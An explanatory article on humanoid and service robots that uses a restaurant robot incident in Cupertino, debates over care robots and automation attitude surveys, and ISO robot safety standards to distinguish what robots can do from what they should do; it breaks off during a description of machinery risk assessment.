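# What robots can do and what they should be allowed to do

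## What is the difference between a robot being able to do a task and being suited to it?

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot, a vehicle or a drone. Millions of robots already work on factory floors, and consumers buy tens of millions more each year to vacuum rugs and mow lawns, according to Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World*. Humanoids, which are newer, have a roughly human shape, usually with two arms and either legs or a wheeled base. Makers shipped nearly 25,000 of them in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to market figures in City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors*. A robot lawnmower has one job, but the buyer of a humanoid has to choose its jobs, and so has to ask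 whether it should do a task in a given place as well as whether it can.

### The dancing robot in Cupertino

In March 2026, a video spread of a humanoid robot dancing into a table at a Haidilao restaurant in Cupertino, California. Haidilao is a Chinese company and the world's largest hot pot chain. The robot is there to entertain customers by dancing, greeting them, making a heart shape with its hands and giving high-fives, but it does not serve food, according to *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao hot pot* (Ngo, 2026), which retells a report by The Mercury News, a local paper.

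KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant* describes a two-minute video in which diners laughed and filmed while a robot waved its arms and kicked its legs. The robot then moved too close to a table, and its hands began hitting the tabletop, sending chopsticks and sauce flying. One employee tried and failed to pull it away. Two more joined her, but its legs kept marching while they held it. One held it from behind while trying to reach its control app, and all three had to duck under its arms. Staff eventually deactivated the robot, and it froze mid-move. An employee said the damage amounted to a few spilled sauces.

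The employee and the company each gave an account of the cause. Landymore's *Restaurant Re-Deploys Robot After Dishware-Smashing Freakout* quotes the employee telling The Mercury News that someone had "pressed the 'crazy dance' in a tight space". The American Bazaar reports that Haidilao told NBC News the robot "was not malfunctioning or out of control" and that its movements were preprogrammed. The company said a guest had asked for the robot to come nearer, outside its typical setting, and the limited space affected its movements. It also said the robot was part of a pilot, according to SFist's *Viral video of dancing robot going nuts in restaurant was from Cupertino* (2026).

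The accounts differ over whether somebody made a mistake, but they largely agree that a preset routine ran in a space too small for it. The employee's remark also mentions the tight space. OECD's *Restaurant Service Robots Cause Disruption and Safety Concerns in Texas and California*, an entry in the intergovernmental body's monitor of AI incidents, classes the event as a malfunction. But an AI system wrote the entry and inferred the malfunction from the fact that staff had to restrain the robot. KTVU left open the possibility of a software glitch, but neither the employee nor the company reported one. Haidilao's known remedy also fits the employee's and company's accounts. ABC7 News' *Dancing robot restrained by staff at Cupertino restaurant after causing chaos* (2026) reports that staff stationed the robot near the entrance and that it now dances more slowly.

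### Capability, appropriateness and the terms around them

Capability is what a robot can do under stated conditions, with a stated success rate. Reliability is how steadily the robot maintains that rate over many attempts and long hours. Appropriateness is whether a robot should do a given task in a given place, among given people, all things considered. The Haidilao robot did rather well on capability and reliability, since it could dance and kept dancing while three people held on to it, but its performance failed on appropriateness.

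The deployer is the organisation or person who puts a robot to work in a particular place, here Haidilao. The deployer has to judge the whole application, meaning the robot together with its tool, task, workpiece and surroundings. A dance by the front door and the same dance beside a laid table are two different applications, which is roughly why safety standards for industrial robots address the application rather than the robot alone.

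Intended use is the use for which the maker designs, tests and documents a product. Foreseeable misuse is use the maker did not intend but could expect from ordinary human behaviour. The American Bazaar thought the robot looked like an X2, a humanoid made by the Chinese company AgiBot that is 1.31 metres tall and weighs about 35 kilograms. Nobody seems to have confirmed this, but the X2's documents illustrate both terms. AgiBot's 2025 user manual tells users to avoid cramped or crowded places, and to keep at least a metre around the robot free of objects and people while it plays a stored performance. Dancing next to a table of diners is therefore outside the intended use.

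It is also easy to foresee, because a waiter whose job is to please guests will oblige when one asks it to come closer. The X2's publicity encourages this, with iF Design's *Agibot-X2* (2025) presenting it as a robot that can have close contact with people. The manual is not quite consistent either. AgiBot recommends the same clear metre whenever the robot performs upper-body gestures on a voice command, but those gestures include a hug and a high-five. The standard model's arm reaches only 437 millimetres before the hand, so a guest has to enter the clear zone to accept a high-five.

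Stopping the robot is a related difficulty. The X2 has an emergency stop, although Boran, in *The robot didn't go rogue*, blames people for forgetting to build a big red button. To trigger the stop, an operator presses three buttons together on the handheld controller, or taps a button in the app and then confirms. Every joint then loses its force and the robot collapses to the floor. In a hot pot restaurant, the 35-kilogram robot would fall near bowls of hot soup, so a stop that makes sense in a laboratory may be a poor one there. AgiBot also forbids users to intervene in the robot's movements by hand while it is running, but three untrained or half-trained waiters will intervene anyway.

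### How people control current robots

The oldest method is the scripted routine. A designer defines a movement as a series of positions for each joint, which the robot stores. Someone starts the routine with a button, an app or a spoken command. The motors then move the joints through the positions in order, while a balance program makes small corrections to keep the robot upright. Unless the designer has added obstacle sensing, the series runs the same way whether the nearest table is three metres away or thirty centimetres. Rainbow Robotics, another robot maker, warns that in tight or cluttered spaces the balance corrections may send its robot in unexpected directions, which would fit Haidilao's remark about limited space.

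Restaurants have long used robots that depend on the conditions of a particular room. In 1983, two robot waiters at a Chinese deli in Pasadena were known to drop food and spin in circles when police radios were operating nearby, according to a newspaper report quoted in Air & Space Magazine's *The Disco-Blasting Robot Waiters of 1980s Pasadena*.

The second possibility is that a remote operator watches the robot, directly or through its cameras, and steers it with a joystick or a virtual-reality headset, while software on the robot turns each command into joint movements. The operator can handle an unfamiliar room much better than a script can, but loses that advantage at a blind corner or when the signal is weak. AgiBot also warns that a controller low on power may fail to switch the robot's mode and so cause it to fall. Ngo calls the Haidilao robot "remote-controlled", but if the movements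 were preprogrammed, the remote only let staff choose a routine, which then ran by itself.

The newest method is the vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. It produces a short stretch of movement, then repeats the process with a new image, so the robot can adjust if somebody moves the cup it is reaching for. Developers train these models on practice in simulation and on examples, many of them recorded while people steered robot arms remotely. The models become less reliable when the room differs from the examples. Roboticists call one form of this problem the reality gap, in which a task that is easy in a simulator fails on a real floor because of friction, soft materials or odd lighting.

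City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes the work needed to close that gap in a workshop run by ZhaoFeng Mechanical, a Chinese maker of wheel hub bearings. When humanoids first arrived, their hands could not hold the parts steadily, and engineers put them through about 15,000 training grasps. Oil stains, passing workers and changing light then required more rounds of data collection. The article, by an industry analyst, estimates that simulation alone brings a model to a score of 30 to 60, practice in a training ground to about 80, and only data from the production line itself to a success rate above 98 per cent. The scale is loose, but the order shows that the last and most valuable part of the training came from the workshop where the robots were going to work.

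### What humanoids do reliably in late 2026

ZhaoFeng is also one of the better-documented cases of humanoids doing daily work. Over a year, a dozen or so humanoids ran for about 1,000 hours and handled more than 60,000 parts, with a success rate above 98 per cent. That is only about 20 hours a week, and far less per machine if the figure is a total for the whole group. Each loading cycle takes them 35 to 40 seconds, while a skilled worker takes about 15. The analyst thinks they are useful mainly to small and medium-sized firms whose production lines change too often for a fixed robot arm, and expects them to remain unable to do wiring, welding, painting and polishing in car production for at least eight more years.

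Other work is similarly narrow. Digit, a humanoid from the American company Agility Robotics, has reportedly moved more than 100,000 containers at a warehouse in Georgia. Figure 02, from Figure AI, spent over 1,250 hours placing sheet metal for welding during an eleven-month pilot at a BMW plant. Entrepreneur en Español's *Los robots humanoides están por llegar al trabajo* gives these totals without error rates, so they are better evidence of endurance than of reliability.

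Tests and demonstrations are weaker evidence still. In a single test at a Siemens factory in Germany, a humanoid worked by itself for more than eight hours, completed over 90 per cent of its tasks and handled about 60 containers an hour, according to Banker's *Siemens и NVIDIA тестват хуманоиден робот, който работи 8 часа във фабрика* (2026). In November 2026 the electronics and car maker Xiaomi released a video of humanoids sorting car parts through a shift of about eight hours. Playtech's *Roboții umanoizi Xiaomi au muncit opt ore într-o fabrică auto* points out that some of the footage runs at up to a hundred times normal speed, and that Xiaomi didn't say how many parts the robots sorted, what their success rate was or how many times people intervened. For an earlier job, fitting fasteners, the company had reported 90.2 per cent success over three hours in March and 98 per cent by July.

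It is not yet clear whether any of this is profitable. In March 2025 Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, said the gap to general-purpose robots would close in only a few years. That September the roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted that the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Robots have made progress in factories since then, but the analyst who describes ZhaoFeng still lists return on investment among the things that need to improve, so Brooks's forecast has not yet been refuted.

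A success rate also means little without knowing what happens when the robot fails. ZhaoFeng's totals come to about 60 parts an hour, so a 98 per cent success rate allows roughly one failure an hour. A dropped bearing probably does little harm at a loading station, but a robot carrying hot broth at the same pace and success rate would spill a bowl among seated guests about once an hour.

### Why a capable robot may still be the wrong choice

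A robot that can do a task may still be unsuited to it, most obviously because it could injure people nearby. A humanoid collided with and injured an elderly spectator at a public demonstration in Chengdu, according to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026). AgiBot recommends keeping one metre from its small X2, Rainbow Robotics says people and animals must stay at least two metres from its robot, and Brooks advises staying three metres from a full-size walking humanoid. Few restaurants have room to keep a robot even one metre from the nearest chair.

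A robot can also be harmless and finish its task, yet defeat the task's purpose. The American restaurant chain Chili's introduced a robot server called Rita in 2020 and extended the trial to 61 restaurants before halting it in August 2022. Rita moved too slowly and got in the way of the human servers, and 58 per cent of the guests surveyed said that it did not improve their overall experience (Fortune, 2023), though this does not mean that it made their meals worse. A restaurant buys a robot server to make service quicker or more pleasant, and one that obstructs the waiters does neither. Haidilao's robot is an odd counterexample, because it entertained the diners who laughed and filmed until it hit the table.

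A robot can also affect people who never agreed to its presence. Futurism's *Smashing Plates* mentions that police escorted a robot away in March 2026 after it startled an old woman. The article reports no injury, and the robot may have been working properly. Acceptance is difficult for a deployer to secure because one person cannot give it on another's behalf. The guest in Cupertino who asked for the robot to come closer may have been delighted to have it there, but the request did not show that the next table, or the waiters who ended up ducking, accepted it too.

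Finally, some tasks may call for a person. When a guest eats alone at a Haidilao restaurant in China, a waiter will put a large soft toy in the opposite seat so that the guest feels less lonely, according to South China Morning Post's *A first-hand review of Haidilao’s ‘smart’ hotpot restaurant in Beijing*. The newspaper gives this as an example of good service and draws no conclusion about robots. A robot could fetch the toy and, with a camera, identify a guest who is eating alone. Some people may still think the gesture is kind because a person noticed the guest was alone, and making a robot safer, faster or better liked would not provide that. Others will answer that the toy is meant to make the guest feel less lonely, and if it does, it doesn't matter whether a person or a robot brought it.

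## Are there tasks that robots should not do however well they do them?

People may object to a robot bringing a lonely guest a soft toy on grounds of performance or principle. Someone who fears that the robot would startle the guest, or bring the toy to the wrong table, has a performance objection, which better engineering could answer by making the robot good enough at the task. Someone who thinks the kindness has to come from a person has a principle objection, which remains however well the robot does it.

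People often object on principle to a robot doing a task when their real concern is how well it would do it, or the reverse. It helps to suppose that the robot has become safe, cheap and better at the job than any person, and see whether the objection remains. This is harder than it looks, because someone has to define the job. A nurse who chats with a patient while washing him may be doing one task or two. If the chat is part of the washing, a robot that washes in silence does the task badly, and an objection that sounded like one of principle was about performance.

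### Weizenbaum's argument and McCarthy's reply

The MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum made the best-known case for objecting on principle to machines doing certain tasks in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. A decade earlier he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. It understood nothing, yet people confided in it, and some psychiatrists began to talk of automating therapy. Lederberg (1976), a geneticist who reviewed the book, traced its origin to people's habit of treating such a program as an empathic companion.

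*Judging Computation* quotes a passage in which Weizenbaum granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, but held that "they ought not be given such tasks". He added that a computer might reach the correct decision, but on a basis that nobody should accept.

This rests on a distinction between deciding and choosing. The Social Science Research Council's short entry on the book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, describes deciding as a computational activity that somebody can ultimately program. Choosing is the product of judgment, which takes in things outside mathematics, such as emotions, and Weizenbaum thought this capacity was what makes us human. A program that assigns the night shifts in a care home is deciding, because a manager has told it what to minimise. But a daughter who has to settle whether her father should move into the home is choosing, since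 she must judge for herself how much weight to give his safety, his wish to stay where he is, and her own life.

Weizenbaum's argument is roughly that sentencing a criminal or treating a patient in despair requires a choice, and that making such a choice well draws on having lived as a person, with a body, a family and fears. A computer has no such life to draw on, however much people tell it about ours. Even if its sentence matched a wise judge's word for word, the convict would have received a calculation when another human being owed him a judgment. Weizenbaum extended the argument to any function that involves respect, understanding and love between people, and called proposals to give such functions to computers obscene.

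He did not hold this position consistently. He also wrote that nobody should now give computers tasks that demand wisdom, because nobody yet knows how to make computers wise. This objection is about performance, so it would no longer apply if somebody built a wise computer.

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", reviewed the book under the title *An Unreasonable Book* (1976) and called it moralistic and incoherent. He wrote that using programs as psychotherapists would be moral if it cured people. His only objection was that he doubted computer science was up to it, and he wasn't sure that psychiatrists were either. He also complained that such heated, vague moralising invites abuse by authoritarians. That is a fair warning about any list of forbidden tasks, because people can't tell when a ban is a mistake unless someone states the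 reason for it.

Weizenbaum (1976) answered that McCarthy had misread him. The book's main point, he wrote, was that no single perspective, whether that of computers, science, religion or political dogma, is enough to understand the world. That claim is much milder than calling a research proposal obscene, and it doesn't help anyone decide which tasks robots should not do. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum’s Computer Power and Human Reason*, thought that even readers whom the book did not alarm could use it to sharpen their moral criteria. Benjamin Kuipers, then at MIT, praised McCarthy's review but wrote in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (1976) that shrill accusations against AI researchers had obscured some important concerns. Ten years later, McCarthy's *Reply to Weizenbaum* (1986) still referred people to his review.

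The two men disagree about whether the value of a task lies wholly in its result. McCarthy's test suits the treatment of depression fairly well, since a depressed patient mainly wants to get better. It suits prison sentencing less well, because a convict can reasonably demand that somebody give reasons for the sentence and answer for them. A follower of McCarthy could reply that accountability is just another result, and that a court could secure it by having an official review and sign whatever sentence the machine proposes. But if the official reads the proposal before signing it, a person is judging again.

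### Care of the elderly

Care is a better test of this question than sentencing because it combines tasks that seem purely physical, such as lifting and washing, with company and affection. Robot makers would also like their machines to do this work in countries that are short of carers.

The philosophers Robert and Linda Sparrow argued against using robots as company for older people in *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006). Older people need affection from someone who cares about them, and a robot doesn't care about anyone, so a care home resident who feels loved by one is mistaken. People want to actually be loved, not just to believe they are, so the feeling doesn't give the resident what she lacked. Whoever bought the robot to produce that feeling has also deceived her. The Sparrows concluded that replacing real social contact with imitations is both misguided and unethical.

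Ordinary people raise the same worry. Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues (2025), in *Who Owns the Robot?*, held interviews and workshops with 22 people in Cambridge about robots that coach users in mental wellbeing. The participants brought up emotional safety more than physical safety. One visitor to a science festival said that the user's "affection won't be returned". A humanities researcher said it would be disappointing to have to explain who you are to a robot that had once supported you. Engineers can fix the second problem, which is about memory, but the first would remain unless somebody built a robot that really had feelings.

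The reply is that a user need not be fooled. People cry at films and talk to houseplants without holding false beliefs about either. A resident who knows that her robot feels nothing and likes it anyway is not being deceived. Someone with advanced dementia may be unable to remember that the robot feels nothing, and in that case the Sparrows' premise is true. But it is also true of the dolls and soft toys that many homes already give to residents with dementia, and few people think a nurse does wrong by handing one over. The argument is strongest when a home uses the robot's show of affection in place of any affection from people, but the main wrong in that case is that the home has left the resident alone.

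The Sparrows feared this even from robots that show no affection. The cleaner who mops a resident's room may be the only person who talks to her that day, so a floor-cleaning robot can take company away. Care homes are short of money, and the Sparrows expected managers to turn the hours that robots saved into smaller staffs. Optimists answer that a robot that mops and lifts frees carers to sit down and talk. The same robot could lead to either outcome. The objection therefore fits neither label neatly, because a manager can remove it by keeping the staff and giving them time to talk, but better mopping cannot.

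In *Granny and the Robots* (2012), Amanda and Noel Sharkey, who work on robotics and its ethics, listed six concerns about robots that care for old people. These included lost human contact, lost privacy and the feeling of being treated as an object, as when a machine lifts or feeds someone without his say. Isolation can also damage health, and the Sharkeys pointed to research that links a wide social network to a lower risk of dementia. They did not reject care robots, and thought that careful use could make old people less dependent on others. Much of their worry about dignity concerns who is in control, since a man may keep more dignity using a lift he operates himself than being lifted by two carers.

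Some people may also prefer a robot for intimate tasks because it has no opinion of the body it washes. Axelsson and colleagues cite studies in which prospective users named the lack of judgement as an advantage of a robot coach over a human one, and another in which people told a robot more about their lives when they were stressed or lonely. Those studies concerned talking to robots, however, and there is some evidence that people prefer human help with washing. Smarr and colleagues (2014), in *Domestic Robots for Older Adults*, asked 21 Americans aged 65 to 93 which kinds of help they would take from a robot. They tended to prefer a robot for housework and a person for bathing and dressing. The sample is too small to settle much, and even a large majority would not justify denying a robot to a man who dreads being washed by a nurse. Dignity seems to favour offering both, though people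 have little real choice if the robot comes at once and the nurse comes after an hour.

In *Carebots and Caregivers* (2011), the philosopher Shannon Vallor considers how robot care would affect caregivers. She argues that caring for someone teaches people patience and empathy, and helps them understand that they will need help in their turn. A society that left all of this work to machines might look after its old people very well and still lose something, because fewer of its members would have learned to care. This is the clearest example of an objection in principle, because better robots would make the problem worse by giving people less reason to do the caring themselves.

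Much of the answer comes from Vallor herself, who points out that carers who are exhausted and alone with the work burn out instead of growing in empathy. A machine that takes part of the load could therefore protect the empathy she values. An old man with a bedsore also has no duty to wait for a human carer so that the carer can become more virtuous. Vallor's argument gives a society good reason to keep people involved in care, but it is a weak reason to refuse a robot to a particular resident.

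All of these arguments compare the robot with a good carer who has time, and many residents have no such carer. The World Health Organization reports that two in three staff in nursing homes and similar institutions admitted to abusing residents in the past year, under a broad definition that includes neglect and psychological abuse. In 2010 the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh warned against expecting machines to provide a depth of care that human carers often do not. Bad care is a reason to improve care, and a robot that makes understaffing bearable may remove the pressure to do so. But withholding robots for that reason would leave current residents to put up with neglect for the sake of a reform that may never come.

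### What robots have done in care homes

The largest controlled trial of a care robot tested Paro, a furry mechanical seal from Japan that moves and makes noises in response to touch and sound. Moyle and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms*, enrolled 415 residents with dementia in 28 care facilities in Queensland, Australia. They randomly assigned each facility to one of three groups: 138 residents had Paro, 140 had a Paro with its robotic functions switched off, and 137 had their usual care. Residents in the two seal groups each spent 15 minutes alone with the seal, three times a week for ten weeks. Researchers scored the residents' mood, agitation and engagement from video.

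Residents with the working seal looked at it and talked more than residents with the switched-off one. In video recordings, they also showed more pleasure and less agitation than residents receiving usual care. But the working seal did no better than the switched-off one on mood or agitation, and a standard agitation questionnaire showed no difference among the three groups. A soft toy may therefore provide much of the comfort. A later cost analysis of the same trial found the toy marginally better value for money.

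The quarrel about deception concerns the part of the machine that imitates life, and that part did least for the residents' mood. The trial is less useful than it looks for the quarrel about contact, because no group got 15 minutes with a friendly person. It therefore can't show whether a robot makes up for a lack of human company.

The anthropologist James Wright did months of fieldwork for *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023) in a nursing home in Kanagawa, near Tokyo, while it tried three robots: Paro, the robot seal; Hug, a lifting robot; and Pepper, a humanoid on wheels that led exercise sessions. Staff gave up on Hug after a few days because wheeling it from room to room took time away from residents. One resident grew so attached to Paro that she would not eat or go to bed without it, and staff had to keep watch over the seal and its users. Residents would not join in Pepper's exercises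 unless a carer stood beside it and did them too. Overall, the robots added to the carers' work. Wright also reports that only about one in ten of more than 9,000 Japanese care institutions had introduced any care robot by 2019, despite years of public funding.

That evidence comes from one home using the robots of a decade ago, and most of the problems were with the robots' performance. A lighter Hug or a more engaging Pepper might have saved time. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka, 2021), a broader study of 860 Japanese nursing homes, found more favourable results. It used regional differences in robot subsidies to help separate the robots' effects from differences between the homes that buy them and those that don't. Homes that adopted robots employed more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts, and had less trouble keeping staff. Regular nurses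 earned less a month, which the economists read as a sign of a lighter workload. These findings count against the Sparrows' prediction that robots would shrink the staff, but they don't show whether anybody used any time saved to talk to residents, which was the Sparrows' main concern.

On this evidence, nobody has shown that robots should be kept out of elderly care altogether. The objections in principle are strongest when a machine replaces the people who would otherwise have kept a resident company, and weak when the machine is a hoist.

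### Does the public object to performance or to principle?

The public may not share philosophers' concerns. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School surveyed Americans about the distinction for a 2025 working paper, *Performance or Principle*. Their sample of 2,357 adults matched the adult population in age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation. Each respondent rated ten occupations drawn at random from a list of 940, which produced 23,570 ratings, or about 25 for each occupation.

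*Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026), a set of seminar slides, reproduces much of the design. Respondents saw an occupation's official title and description, then said whether, given current capabilities, AI should assist workers with the job's core tasks and whether it should do those tasks by itself. They then answered again for an imagined AI that outperforms people at those tasks for much less money.

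With current AI, a majority of raters supported full automation for 30.0 per cent of occupations, plus or minus about three points. With the imagined AI, this rose to 58.3 per cent. Support for using AI only as an aid was much higher, at 94 per cent with current AI and nearly 96 per cent with the imagined AI, according to *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), an article on the survey.

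To find objections of principle, Friis and Riley used a separate scale of seven statements, such as that a job "should remain off-limits to machines" no matter how advanced AI becomes. They averaged the answers into a repugnance score from 1 to 7, and classed an occupation as morally repugnant to automate if the whole confidence interval around its average lay above the midpoint of 4. About 12 per cent of occupations met this test. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post that reprints the abstract, lists the highest scores as 5.91 for clergy, 5.86 for childcare workers, 5.64 for marriage and family therapists, 5.62 for administrative law judges and 5.52 for athletes. File clerks had the lowest score, 2.17. The therapists and administrative law judges in the top five closely resemble the psychiatrist and judge that Weizenbaum used as his two examples half a century earlier.

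Friis and Riley conclude that most resistance to AI is about performance and will fade. Their figures support a more cautious reading. Today 30 per cent of occupations have majority support for automation. With a better and cheaper AI, another 28 per cent would, which is two-fifths of those now without it. In about 12 per cent, the public finds automation repugnant. In the remaining 30 per cent or so, which include nuclear reactor operators, sports physicians and bakers, the public neither supports automation nor finds it clearly repugnant. Some respondents may not have believed in the flawless AI they had to imagine, and others may have been thinking of workers' wages. Because the imagined AI was both better and cheaper, nobody can tell how much of the shift is due to quality and how much to price.

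The figure of 12 per cent is also less firm than it sounds. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes these occupations as meeting complete, unyielding rejection. But an occupation counts if its average score is reliably above the midpoint, so a fair number of raters may be quite happy to see the job automated. With only 25 ratings per occupation, the confidence intervals are also wide. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 1.5, the interval would reach about 0.6 either side of the average, and an occupation would need to average around 4.6 to count. A larger survey would probably move some occupations out of the ambivalent middle, in one direction or the other.

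*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) gives the most systematic answer to what makes an application acceptable. In the study, 589 Americans each saw 12 of 100 uses and treatments of AI, which ranged from tedious office tasks to a romantic relationship with a robot. For each one, they ticked which of five qualities applied: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, and reducing accountability. They then rated how acceptable it was, from 1 to 7. Letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons was rated least acceptable, at 1.31.

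The shares of people who ticked the five qualities predicted 91.4 per cent of the variation in average acceptability among the 100 items. The researchers predicted each item from a model fitted only to the other 99. Risk and benefit alone predicted 69.6 per cent. For uses by organisations, an increase of 50 percentage points in the share of people who call a use unnatural goes with a drop of about 1.3 points in acceptability, compared with about 1.1 for dishonesty and 0.8 for risk.

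Performance objections are roughly about risk and benefit. Objections that a use is dishonest or unnatural are closer to objections of principle, and dishonesty is more or less the Sparrows' complaint. So the public seems to combine both kinds of objection in a single judgment and give a good deal of weight to the second. But people who dislike a use may tick every bad quality on the list, which would inflate the prediction. Eriksson and colleagues checked for this by averaging the ticks of those who accepted a use and those who rejected it. The predicted share fell to 46.6 per cent, which is half the headline figure but still a lot.

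People with more experience of a particular use found it more acceptable and less unnatural. A use may come to feel less unnatural as people get used to it, in which case some objections that seem principled come from unfamiliarity. It is equally possible that people try only what they already approve of, and we can't tell which from a survey taken at one time.

The European Commission's *Public Attitudes towards Robots* (2012) interviewed 26,751 people across the then 27 EU member states. Asked where governments should ban robots, 60 per cent named the care of children, elderly people and the disabled, 34 per cent named education and 27 per cent named healthcare. The Pew Research Center's *Automation in Everyday Life* (2017) asked 4,135 American adults about a robot caregiver, and 59 per cent would not want one for themselves or a relative. The reason they gave most often was that a robot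 lacks human touch or compassion.

Both surveys are old, and almost nobody who answered them had encountered a care robot. In both, as in the newer work, care is near the top of the tasks people want to keep for humans. But the 60 per cent in the European survey who wanted a ban were not asked whether they would still want one if the robot were better than the carer, so they may object either to how well a robot would provide care or to a robot providing it at all. Pew's answer is ambiguous too, because a robot might get touch right but, on most views, not compassion.

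*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint, reports four studies of how people come to treat AI as a matter of right and wrong. Few Americans in its representative samples opposed AI outright, but most of those who did said they would not change their view even if AI proved beneficial. An earlier version found this pattern for AI art, AI companionship and legal AI, three of the four applications it covered. This need not contradict Friis and Riley. They counted occupations across the whole public, while the preprint looks at the minority who are opposed, so most people might accept a better machine even if most firm opponents would not.

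The preprint also reports that attitudes to the different applications fit a single underlying factor, a general moral feeling about AI. If so, a person's objection to a robot carer may have little to do with care. But in Eriksson and colleagues' data, differences among applications account for 36.7 per cent of the variance in individual ratings, so a general feeling can't fully explain them.

### What such surveys can and cannot settle

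Most of these surveys ask about AI in general and about whole occupations, so their ratings don't distinguish between the tasks within a job. A nursery would use a robot for particular tasks, such as carrying laundry, reading a story or watching sleeping babies, and a parent could accept the first and refuse the last. Downes and colleagues found a similar distinction in interviews with academics and communications staff about generative AI. One lecturer would let it draw out the key points for a lecture but not write the lecture, since that "wouldn't be my contribution".

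The surveys also record stated opinions about machines most respondents have never used and jobs that are mostly not their own. Riley acknowledges that respondents did not rate their own occupations, and that people may feel less comfortable once automation starts. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) did ask workers about their own tasks. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation made up only 1.26 per cent of use of the chatbot Claude in a sample from the winter of 2024–25. Part of the gap may reflect who had heard of Claude at the time, but it shows how much what workers want can differ from what they use. The evidence that moral views affect behaviour is better. In the moralisation preprint, some participants later did a grading task in which using AI would have benefited them, and those who scored one standard deviation higher on moralisation used it 42 per cent less.

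Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, measures principled opposition by agreement with three statements, one of which is that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. The paper acknowledges that such statements are less suited to measuring opposition that depends on outcomes, because they don't vary the number of civilians harmed or how well the weapon works. It is easy to agree to "never" when the question mentions no drawback to refusing. Friis and Riley at least gave respondents a reason to accept the machine, by describing it as better and cheaper.

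Even a perfect survey of what people reject would not establish what is wrong. Friis and Riley cite genetically modified crops and stem cell research as potentially beneficial technologies that public moral concern held back. They also found that the occupations the public protects tend to pay more and to employ more White workers and more women. That pattern is hard to explain by dignity and care alone, and a regulator who adopted the public's list would be protecting some people who are already well off. Majority support does not prove that a robot should do a task either. Care home residents are a small part of any national sample, so the rest of the country can easily outvote them on who should wash them.

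Dismissing the objectors as irrational would be just as wrong. An early abstract of the moralisation preprint treats opposition that no benefit would change as a sign that people judged by moral intuition and added their reasons later. But Weizenbaum would also have said that no benefit would change his view, and he wrote a book of reasons for it. Asking people only whether they would change their minds can't distinguish a considered principle from a gut feeling. In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) grants that moralising AI could be reasonable and then asks whether it is, according to the introduction by her supervisor, Michael Inzlicht.

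Whether a task should be closed to robots has to be argued task by task, and the scores are little help because they don't show the reasons behind them. Athletes and administrative law judges score within a tenth of a point of each other, but for different reasons. A race exists to find out what people can do, so a machine that runs faster isn't doing the athlete's job. With judges, the reason has more to do with who answers for the decision, and keeping a responsible person in charge might be enough to address it. With childcare, it may be the child's need to attach to someone who can love them back. Each reason rules out different work, and none of them rules out supporting tasks such as raking the long-jump pit, carrying the court's files or washing the nursery floor.

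## Why do safety standards judge the application and not the robot?

A nursery may let a robot wash its floor but refuse to let it care for children, so judging the robot in general would not help the nursery much. Safety engineers take a similar view of injury risk, because a robot that is harmless in one job can be dangerous in another.

The main international safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, published a new two-part edition in February 2025. The first part, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers the robot on its own, which it treats as an incomplete machine. The second, whose British edition is BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers the whole application.

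### One arm, two jobs

For years makers have sold light, force-sensing arms as "collaborative robots", or cobots, meaning that people could work beside them without a fence. Makers shipped nearly 150,000 of them in 2025, according to figures in Manufacturing Dive. The new edition of the standard drops the term. A maker can still build in helpful features, such as a limit on force, but ISO now holds that "only the application can be developed, verified and validated as a collaborative application".

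Suppose a robot arm on a packing bench moves boxes of tissues in the morning and loose blades for paper cutters in the afternoon, while a worker beside it tapes up cartons. The arm, its speed and its force limit are the same all day. If the arm bumps the worker's hand with a box, the box crumples. A much gentler bump with a blade could cut a tendon, because the blade concentrates the force on a tiny area. For example, a push of 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water, exerts 0.1 newtons per square centimetre when spread over the side of a box measuring 10 centimetres by 10. The same push exerts 1,000 newtons per square centimetre through a blade edge 20 millimetres long and a twentieth of a millimetre thick.

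The arm's maker can't know which load the buyer will choose, so no test of the arm alone can cover both jobs. BSI similarly compares a hot metal bolt with a box of paper tissues, where the smaller load is the dangerous one. The surroundings matter too. Rosanne Jessop, who runs the safety company Pilz in Australia and New Zealand, points out in Packaging News that a factory can put the same robot in a fenced cell or an open space.

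John Jakomin, a robotics engineer, told Manufacturing Dive that the new wording is an "overdue correction". Careful engineers were already assessing each installation, so it changes little for them. It matters more to buyers who might otherwise see a robot labeled "collaborative" and assume that someone had already done the assessment.

### A machinery risk assessment, step by step

The general method comes from ISO 12100, a standard for machines of all kinds. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) explains that the method has two steps, assessing the risk and then reducing it, and that the standards for particular kinds of robot add detail.

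The engineer begins by defining the use and its limits. For the afternoon job, the engineer writes down that the arm lifts one blade at a time from a rack to a carton and that only trained adults work at the bench, along with the arm's speed and reach. The limits also include foreseeable misuse. For example, a worker in a hurry will probably reach in to straighten a jammed carton without stopping the arm.

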